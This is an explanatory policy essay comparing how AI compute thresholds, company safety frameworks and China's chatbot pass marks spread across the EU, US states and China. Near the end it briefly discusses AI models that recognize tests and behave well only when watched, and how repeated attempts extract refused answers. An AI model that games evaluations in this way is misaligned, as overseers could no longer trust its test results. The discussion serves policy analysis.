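Anthropic already sells its models in Europe, where the lower threshold applies to it, so a matching American rule would add fewer duties for Anthropic than for a smaller competitor that doesn't sell in Europe or has stayed below 10^26. This is the second step of Vogel's California effect, in which a company that already meets a strict rule has a reason to want it elsewhere. The proposal isn't necessarily self-serving, because a company that worries about dangerous models could favour a lower threshold to cover more of them.

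Even if Congress adopted the EU's number, the federal and EU rules could differ. Congress would have to decide whether to count compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, and whether a developer could argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. The state laws would also keep their own number unless Congress overrode them, although California's officials must consider federal definitions when they recommend changes. Until the state legislature acted on such a recommendation, a developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations could have duties under EU and federal law but not under California's.

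## How companies apply one jurisdiction's rule everywhere

A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train has safety duties in Europe but not in California. Because it has only one model to train and test, it may find it easier to follow European procedures everywhere than only for its European business. This is called de facto diffusion, and companies usually do it to save money.

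### A calculation for three markets

Suppose a company sells an AI model in Europe, Japan and the United States, and Europe introduces a strict safety rule. The figures here are invented. Complying costs $10 million a year in Europe. If the company also sold the European version in the United States, it would lose $6 million a year there, because the product would be slower and refuse more requests. Selling that version in Japan would gain it $1 million, because some customers would treat European compliance as a sign of quality.

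The company also has to consider the cost of maintaining a second version for places without the rule. The table shows each plan's yearly cost, in addition to the $10 million.

| Plan | If a second version costs $20 million | If a second version costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| European version everywhere | $5 million | $5 million |
| European version in Europe and Japan, second version in the United States | $19 million | $1 million |
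| European version in Europe only | $20 million | $2 million |

Selling a second version in the United States would save the company $6 million. If creating that version costs more than $6 million, the company sells the European version everywhere. If it costs less, Americans get their own version and the European rule spreads only to Japan.

The company could also leave Europe. Staying costs $15 million in total if a second version is expensive, but only $11 million if it is cheap. So if the company makes $13 million a year in Europe before these costs, it stays only if a second version is cheap. A product that is hard to split into versions helps a rule spread, but it also gives companies more reason to leave. This is why Bradford's theory requires a large market.

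Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse companies' choices in much the same way. They add that customers' reactions matter in every market. If compliance makes a product worse and many Europeans stop buying it, the European market shrinks and the company has less reason to stay.

### What an AI company can split

Training is the hardest part to separate by market. A run of 10^26 operations can cost more than $100 million, and training a separate model for another market would cost as much again. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", because the company changes something basic at the start and then has to maintain two sets of technology.

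A filter that blocks certain outputs is much easier to vary by country than the model itself, since it can check where the user is. Companies can also vary release dates, product features and terms of service. Governments sometimes force companies to treat groups of users differently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive blocking access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. Anthropic did not need to train a separate model for foreigners to comply.

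Safety testing is easy to extend to other jurisdictions because a developer that tests a model for biological weapons risks before its European release already has the results when it releases the model in California. Safeguards built into the model also apply everywhere, but a developer can vary access controls by country. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes both kinds, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and checking the identity of users who want advanced hacking capabilities.

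However, a costly change to training does not always spread. Markus Anderljung has pointed out that a rule requiring companies to train on European data could weaken the EU's influence abroad, because a company would need a separate model for Europe and would have little reason to sell it anywhere else.

### Duties can travel without the trigger

A company can follow a law's duties worldwide without adopting the law's threshold. For example, a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations exceeds both the EU's threshold and California's, so its developer could write one set of procedures for both places without deciding which threshold is better. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, nothing would change for this model.

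OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses California's definition of frontier models and the EU's definition of models with systemic risk separately, so each law keeps its own trigger. OpenAI's older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". METR's template suggests that developers run light tests each time their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles. If its methods stayed the same, a developer moving from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would run these tests three times, and neither legal threshold would affect the timing.

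The threshold matters more to developers whose models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, counts around fifteen such models and three above 10^26. The true figures may be higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. The developers of the models in that range might apply European safety procedures in California too, but California could not penalise them under SB 53 if they stopped.

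The four-fifths ratio spread when developers took it from a toolkit without the legal process around it. Frontier developers, by contrast, are more likely to adopt a process from the law but not the number.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecasts three months before ChatGPT came out, when the draft AI Act had no compute threshold. They focused on the systems the draft called high-risk, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant versions of some of these abroad, particularly medical devices, certain legal technology and some software for managing workers. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, because those markets tend to be regional. They thought the requirements for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were especially likely to spread.

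They were more tentative about foundation models. They thought developers might build EU requirements into a model so that products based on it would comply by default, and that lawmakers might add rules for such models before finishing the Act. Lawmakers did add them, and those rules contain the 10^25 threshold.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"* records his November 2022 debate with Anderljung. Engler's main example was hiring software, where many vendors already build a separate model for each job posting, so building some of them to a European standard adds little cost. Such a vendor might use European record-keeping everywhere because one system is simpler, but leave out risk management and human oversight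 in places where "no one's holding our feet to the fire".

Engler accepted that companies would not want to put different algorithms into the same medical device. But American manufacturers sell heavily in Europe and have long helped shape its standards, so he doubted that the EU would set the rules alone. He also thought running two versions would be much harder for a global platform like LinkedIn than for an ordinary hiring vendor.

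Engler and Anderljung disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest, and Anderljung wondered during the debate whether they differed only in how they summarised their views. Engler's distinction between record-keeping and human oversight is probably more useful than either title, because it predicts which parts of a law will spread. Company behaviour in 2025 and 2026 can test only some of these forecasts, since most of the evidence is about general-purpose models rather than hiring software or medical devices.

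### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, so it is the most closely tied to the 10^25 threshold.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. When the first names came out, Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories for Euronews. Elon Musk's xAI agreed only to the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

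Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence that a company will change what it does outside Europe, because even a company that plans to comply only in Europe has good reasons to sign. The Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

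Many companies were also doing much of what the code recommends before it came out. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's safety measures with companies' published practices, and CSIS reports that it found a great deal of agreement. Even Meta, which declined to sign the code, has a safety framework. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), which compares developers' policies with the code, lists a version dated 14 July 2025, four days before Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign.

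CSIS therefore doubts that the similarities between American and European rules come from a Brussels effect. It argues that laws and company policies evolved together, with many of the same people involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired the group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code. If CSIS is right, the EU's rules codified industry practice at least as much as they changed it.

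A law can still matter when companies already have voluntary policies. Anthropic has followed a voluntary policy on extreme risks since 2023, and it supported SB 53 partly because a legal duty stops developers from quietly dropping such commitments when competition increases. A company can also tighten its existing practices in response to a law. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its safety and transparency practices in line with the EU's rules, though OpenAI was writing for Europeans and so had a reason to credit those rules.

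### One safety framework for several laws

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic says it will use the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and it keeps its voluntary policy in a separate document.

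OpenAI (2026) announced a framework on 28 May that serves as its official safety framework under California's law and as the public summary of the one that the EU's code requires. The document does not mention New York, but it may need little change there because New York took most of its law from California.

Combining the laws brought parts of each into the other's jurisdiction. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones. Its definition includes any material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. Those figures match California's law, except that California also counts serious injuries towards the 50, and they now appear in a document that OpenAI uses to explain its compliance in Europe. The EU's own rules define serious incidents much more broadly and can cover a single death.

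The EU's code requires developers to consider the risk of large-scale manipulation, but CSIS found no American state bill that does. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in its shared framework, though it acknowledges that its approach is still exploratory. Anthropic's announcement of its framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Companies subject to the same overlapping laws can therefore publish frameworks that differ in breadth.

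Some duties stay local even in OpenAI's document. OpenAI OpCo, an American company, is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland is responsible for the EU's code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI also promises to revise its report on a model if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It makes this promise only for models subject to the AI Act, though it could easily have made it worldwide.

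METR's template shows how a developer might put such a document together. METR based the August 2025 version mainly on the EU's code, then added California's requirements in November and marked which passages came from which source. METR says the template would not necessarily reduce risks to acceptable levels and does not reflect what METR would recommend if there were no legal requirements.

Incident reporting is harder to unify. Suppose a serious cybersecurity breach counts as an incident under all three sets of rules and puts nobody in immediate danger. The developer would have 72 hours to tell New York, five days to tell the EU and 15 days to tell California. It could investigate once and aim for the shortest deadline, but would still have to send three reports. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine stresses how much the two laws differ but still advises companies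 covered by both to run one programme. That seems sensible if someone tracks the differences.

### Products that companies held back from Europe

Companies have also responded to European rules by holding products back. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Apple kept Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until spring 2025.

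Meta's difficulty was mainly with data protection law, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Neither company was reacting to the compute threshold. Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B in Europe that same month, although it was above the AI Act's threshold. The Act's duties for such models did not yet apply, so the release is weak evidence of how Meta would treat a similar model now.

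Holding a product back is a cheap way for a company to treat one market differently from the rest. The company can train one model for the world and release it in Europe a year late, in which case a European rule delays the product for Europeans without changing it for anyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts depend on companies finding it worthwhile to offer a compliant product in Europe.

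### Few signs of the AI Act in privacy policies

In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of regulation in what companies tell their users. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. A program compared each version with the one before, and two of the researchers sorted the resulting 3,463 changes by subject. The team also compared the dates of the changes with those of 18 events, including product launches and regulators' decisions.

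The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, had a clear influence. Five developers, including DeepSeek in China, used its term "data controller". The AI Act left "only faint traces", and the French company Mistral was the only developer to refer to it explicitly.

Action against a particular company seemed to matter more than a general announcement. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI added material on its legal grounds for using data and how it trained its models. American policies changed little around the time of President Biden's executive order. Tao and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations, because a company may have planned an edit before the event.

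The study is weak evidence against a Brussels effect. The newest privacy policy in the sample took effect in July 2025, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. Those duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and safety, so a company could follow them worldwide without mentioning them in a privacy policy.

Companies can easily split their documents by jurisdiction. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic includes a section for Brazil, and Meta has separate British terms for its AI services. Some companies are also trying to make one text fit more places. OpenAI renamed its section on California privacy rights "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced mentions of California's law with "local law". This made the wording more uniform, but users' rights still depend on where they live.

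Companies also seem to copy one another. Tao and colleagues found that xAI and Alibaba had clauses about user feedback that closely resembled an earlier one from Anthropic. Text that one company wrote to satisfy one country's law could spread this way to companies the law does not cover.

### The case for one rule

There are good arguments for uniform rules, even strict ones. If three governments want the same information in different formats, safety staff spend time on forms that they could have spent on testing. Training a large model takes months, and a developer needs to know at the start what the law will require at the end. Separate laws can also conflict. One government might tell a developer to publish a test result that another wants kept secret for security reasons. When a company follows the strictest rule everywhere, people in countries with no AI law also get some protection.

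Most large developers say they want more uniformity, at least within the United States. Anthropic has called for a federal transparency law to make the rules consistent nationwide. OpenAI and Meta gave SB 53 soft support but warned that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records similar warnings from Google DeepMind, which had opposed SB 1047 as too burdensome.

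These companies may want lighter rules as well as consistent ones. If they wanted only consistency, they could ask Congress to adopt the strictest state's law nationwide. Anthropic comes closest to this, since it has proposed the EU's lower threshold, but its 2025 outline for a federal law called for "flexible, lightweight requirements".

It is hard to tell how much money uniform rules would save, because Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's framework explain what the companies do to comply but not what it costs. Much of the cost is probably fixed, since a developer has to read a law and set up a reporting system however many customers it has. If a second set of rules added $3 million a year, again using invented figures, that would be 3% of revenue for a developer with $100 million in revenue and 0.03% for one with $10 billion. On these figures, a small company that sells in both places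 has more to gain from uniformity, relative to its size, than a large one.

Critics of uniformity reply that large developers gain the most, because they sell almost everywhere and so have the most duplicated work to avoid. A company that sells in only one state has no duplicated work, and it could become subject to a stricter rule from somewhere else. Large developers also have the resources to take part whenever a government writes new rules. CSIS notes that largely the same few companies advised on the various frameworks, and that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

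Uniform rules could eliminate requirements that not every state shares, such as independent evaluation. Drafts of California's and New York's laws required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, but both states dropped the requirement amid industry opposition. Illinois kept it. If Congress replaced the three state laws with the duties they have in common, developers would save money partly because Illinois's requirement would disappear.

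The critics' point is weaker for laws with compute thresholds, which already exempt nearly all small companies. A startup that builds on someone else's model has no frontier duties to duplicate. An American developer that falls between the two thresholds and doesn't sell in Europe would be an exception, because it would take on frontier duties if Congress adopted the European number for consistency.

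## Why evaluation pass marks have spread less

Pass marks, the scores a system must reach before a regulator or company accepts it, are much rarer in AI law than compute thresholds. China published the clearest ones in February 2024, only a few months after the American and European compute thresholds appeared, but no other government seems to have copied them. Europe, California and New York require developers to assess risks but don't set a score that a model must reach, so a developer can often reuse one set of safety tests for all three.

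### What a chatbot must score in China

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the pass marks for companies that offer generative AI to the public. They appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and remain in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

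Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company writes its own test questions and should update them at least once a month. It needs three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each. The table gives the minimum sizes.

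| Test | Questions in bank | Questions sampled | Score required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: are the answers free of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable (900 answers) |
| Refusal: does the model decline harmful questions? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused (285 questions) |
| Over-refusal: does the model decline ordinary questions? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused (15 questions) |

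Suppose a chatbot gives 930 acceptable answers in the content test. It refuses 288 of the harmful questions but also 21 of the ordinary ones, six more than the over-refusal test allows. If the developer loosens the filter and the chatbot refuses 283 harmful questions and 14 ordinary ones, it passes the over-refusal test but now refuses two fewer harmful questions than the refusal test requires. The developer can't solve this by having the chatbot avoid politics altogether, because the ordinary questions must include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

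The 90% pass mark in the content test applies to the average across all risks. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each kind of political or discriminatory content, so the promotion of terrorism might account for 50 questions out of 2,000. A chatbot that failed all of those would get about 25 questions wrong in a sample of 1,000. If it passed every other question, it would still pass the test with a score of about 97.5%.

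Chance also affects the result when the sample is only 300 questions. A chatbot that refuses 94% of harmful questions in the long run, slightly below the pass mark, still has a better than one-in-four chance of passing the refusal test. TC260's instructions don't specify whether a company may draw a new sample after failing. If the company could test the chatbot on three samples and keep the best result, the chance of passing would exceed 60%.

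It is also unclear how binding the figures are. TC260 let companies do the assessment themselves, provided the people responsible signed the report. A company that missed a requirement had to explain why and describe how it planned to meet it. The 2025 standard includes only the 90% figure in its main text and puts the two refusal figures in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard's catalogue entry classes it as recommended.

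In practice, though, China's internet regulator must approve most generative AI models before release, and it can ask for more than the written minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article in which people familiar with the process said that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the 2,000 in the standard. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of a Chinese AI company who said, "We didn't pass the first time; the reason wasn't very clear". The company passed on its second attempt, after months of guessing and adjusting. A foreign government that copied the standard would adopt its percentages but not the officials' unwritten expectations.

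### Why the figures have stayed in China

A legislature that copied a 95% pass mark into law would have to supply its own questions, since few countries want to test a chatbot's loyalty to socialist core values. The 95% would then mean something different, because some questions are harder than others. For example, a chatbot can refuse blunt requests for bomb recipes much more easily than requests disguised as chemistry homework. By contrast, a threshold of 10^26 operations means nearly the same thing in South Korea as in California.

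Numbers can also be misreported as they spread. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) combined the content test's 2,000 questions with the refusal test's 95% pass mark. The refusal test has a separate bank of 500 questions, so a legislature working from that article would have written a different rule.

Apple is the best example of a foreign company that has gone through the Chinese process. Outside China, Apple Intelligence can pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. China's 2024 requirements oblige a company building on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities, and Apple made a deal with Alibaba. The internet regulator had registered Apple Intelligence by July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu supporting it, according to iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026). In October, Tim Cook,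 Apple's executive chairman, said in an interview that it had approval and that a test version, without the AI-powered Siri, would come out later that month (China Daily, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, 2026).

Apple has since let other developers submit compliance declarations, but only for apps they distribute in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). There is no sign that Apple applies the Chinese pass marks in other countries. In Bradford's terms, China has a large market and strict rules, but the market is divisible. A company can use a different model or filter there, and has good commercial reason to, because customers elsewhere would not want the Chinese version.

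The tests might still have some influence abroad through Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A developer in Brazil who builds on one may get some of the refusals its maker trained into it, but can retrain the model and has no duty to check its score on the tests. This would be a little like how fairness toolkits brought the four-fifths ratio to London, except that the toolkits displayed the ratio.

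Governments that wanted to learn from China's experience would have little published evidence to use. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others in private. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt about how far companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models. Without published scores, an outsider can't tell whether services that score 96% cause less harm than those that score 91%.

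### A duty that spread without a number

Outside China, governments have mostly required developers to set their own thresholds, an idea that came from the companies. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it reached a level before the protections were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within the next year.

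At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people used the model, so each company could keep its existing approach. The main constraint was being able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

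At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would define such thresholds themselves by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, saw this as a sign that governments were willing to challenge limits companies had set for themselves. A month before the Paris summit, the Future Society, a nonprofit, was still calling for concrete thresholds in a report, and the summit ended without any common figure.

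Rules then included the duty without setting the numbers. In December 2024, the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice directed developers to describe the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model. The final code still lets developers decide how much risk to accept. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own thresholds, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for these laws and for the EU's rules.

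Lawmakers had a good reason to leave the numbers out of SB 53. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. SB 53 deals with this by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and making them disclose evidence that officials can check. The state would then know more before it wrote stricter rules.

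Leaving out numeric pass marks also made the duty easier to spread. The Seoul commitments could include companies from several countries because none had to accept another's test. When companies use their own tests, two of them can comply with the same law even if one would release a model that the other would hold back.

### The numbers in company frameworks

Companies agree more about which dangers to test for than about how much danger is too much. Raman and colleagues found relative consensus among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, but only some frameworks covered persuasion or deception.

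The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains few numbers, and none of its main capability thresholds is a test score. A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. The policy doesn't give a percentage for how much help is significant.

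A percentage limit would need a baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task using only the internet, 20% can do it with an AI model from 2023, and 25% can do it with a new model. The new model's uplift, the improvement in people's chances of success, is 15 percentage points compared with the internet but 5 points compared with the older model. A limit of 10 points would rule out the new model if the baseline were the internet and allow it if the baseline were the 2023 model. For its separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but another company could reasonably choose a different baseline.

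Anthropic does use numbers in its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also meets it if AI progress reaches, or seems likely to reach, double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, they would instead make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

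Even this threshold depends heavily on judgement, because someone has to estimate the normal rate and decide what caused the change. In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so an outside tester could not have reached the same conclusion just by testing a model.

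Earlier versions of the policy had more figures. Anthropic (2026), in its record of changes, describes how some of them worked out in the first year:

- The company was supposed to repeat its evaluations every three months. It finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse tests.
- The policy called for a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates.
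- One benchmark for autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company replaced the original tasks with others it considered better.

As late as May 2025, some important boundaries still had no number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automated research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy. In the current text, Anthropic says it can't specify in advance, in much detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

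There is little sign of convergence elsewhere either. METR suggests in its template that developers run light tests each time effective compute doubles, whereas Anthropic set its early deadlines in months. OpenAI put California's figures for deaths and damage into its general definition of the risks it covers. Anthropic handles those figures in a separate document and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its voluntary policy.

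### How attempts and effort change a score

A test result depends partly on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task when a tester just asks for an answer, then succeed when the tester tells it to reason step by step or picks the best of several answers. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques like these, though it thought they had probably underestimated its models only slightly. But a company whose models must stay under a strict limit on dangerous ability would have a reason to test them less thoroughly.

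The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a chatbot takes China's refusal test, and each time it sees a harmful question there is a 4% chance that it answers. On one attempt per question, it refuses about 96% and passes. Now suppose the tester asks each question several times and counts it as refused only if the chatbot refuses every time. With k attempts, the expected score is

0.96^k

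which for two attempts is about 92%. The same chatbot now fails, without any change to the model, the questions or the pass mark. In the table, this is chatbot A. Chatbot B also scores 96% on the first attempt, but it always answers the same 12 questions and always refuses the other 288.

| Attempts per question | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96%, pass | 96%, pass |
| 2 | 92%, fail | 96%, pass |
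| 5 | 82%, fail | 96%, pass |
| 10 | 66%, fail | 96%, pass |
| 100 | 2%, fail | 96%, pass |

A test that asks each question once can't distinguish between two chatbots when a persistent user could eventually get nearly anything out of only one of them. The right number of attempts depends on the danger. One attempt may be realistic for a curious teenager, but a criminal can write a program that asks a hundred times. The Chinese texts specify how many questions to sample but not how many times to ask each one, so two companies could follow the instructions and reach different verdicts on the same model.

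Extra attempts raise the score on tests of dangerous abilities. If a hacker can check whether an attack worked, a model that succeeds once in 50 tries may be dangerous. If a mistake would ruin an expensive experiment, the success rate on the first try matters more.

Tests also become less useful once a model answers nearly everything correctly, because its score no longer shows how much more it can do. Testers then need harder questions, and they can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones. China's monthly updates have a milder version of this problem, since a 95% in March and a 95% in April may come from different questions. Measures that need no question bank, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text), avoid this problem.

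Training compute is easier to compare than evaluation scores, because anyone can estimate it with the same formula. If a tester reports that a model scored 40% on a biology test, others could reproduce that figure only if the tester shared the questions, the prompts, the number of attempts and the marking scheme.

### Would common pass marks help?

The best argument for a common pass mark is that companies currently design and grade much of their own safety testing. A customer or official who reads two safety reports can't tell whether the model with the better score is safer or was just given an easier test. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public would bear the harm. Other industries already have common risk limits. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public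 as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A pass mark that bound every developer could also relieve much of the competitive pressure they face. Anthropic cites this pressure as its reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards alone. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, it argues, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, and wants countries to agree on standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. This approach would be less rigid than a shared score but would leave more room for argument.

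Raman and colleagues advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds, set with help from outside experts and with a safety margin for uncertainty. This is reasonable for dangers that testers can measure fairly well. A slightly too strict limit delays a product, whereas waiting for a perfect one could leave no limit in place when a dangerous model arrives.

China's experience shows how companies respond to a pass mark. According to 9to5Mac, the *Wall Street Journal* found that specialized agencies had appeared to help AI companies pass, much as tutors prepare students for college entrance exams. The 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Fixing faults that a test reveals is sensible, but if the company uses the same questions for the final test, a high score mostly shows that the model has learned those questions.

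A pass can also falsely reassure people about dangers the test doesn't cover. TC260 told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no score for any of these. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes separate tests that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, ran in July 2025 on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. Its tests included how models behave when writing code, so these ratings don't contradict the official pass marks, but they do show that a pass on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

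Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a problem exam boards don't usually have. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every year, and a fixed, well-known test would be the easiest to recognize.

On balance, the case for common procedures is stronger than the case for common scores. Regulators could agree on who runs a test, how many attempts the model gets and what the tester must publish, then wait to set a pass mark until they know what different scores mean in practice. New York City's hiring law does something similar by requiring employers to publish impact ratios without setting a minimum. For dangers such as biological weapons, however, publishing a score doesn't stop a company from releasing the model, so a government may still have to set a pass mark eventually.

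Whoever sets an evaluation pass mark will have to keep many of the test questions secret, or developers will train their models on them. A good pass mark is therefore hard to copy, because another government would need access to the questions and to people who can run the test.

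## Whether the compute thresholds pick out the right models

Nobody has to test a model to tell whether it has crossed a compute threshold. Because of this, the threshold is easy to copy but can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. By December 2026 there was good evidence that 10^26 misses some of the most capable models. The main complaint about 10^25 is that it would catch small companies that pose little danger.

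### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing the company uses to train its models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many of these took considerably fewer, and some advanced the frontier of what AI can do. McCandlish co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper that explains C = 6ND, the formula for estimating training compute, so he is unlikely to have made a simple counting mistake.

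According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that links to a clarification from McCandlish, the totals include reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the models are below California's threshold. But McCandlish referred only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above it.

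Anthropic has no frontier-model duties in California for a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is. Even the safety framework that SB 53 requires covers only a developer's frontier models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

People expected otherwise when the law passed. That October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26, and predicted that other major developers would soon cross that threshold. It also warned that better algorithms could produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. For much of Anthropic's 2026 range, the warning proved more accurate than the prediction.

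McCandlish's statement also gives some reason to doubt CSIS's count of three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. If outsiders have been overestimating Claude's training compute, some of those models may belong in a lower range.

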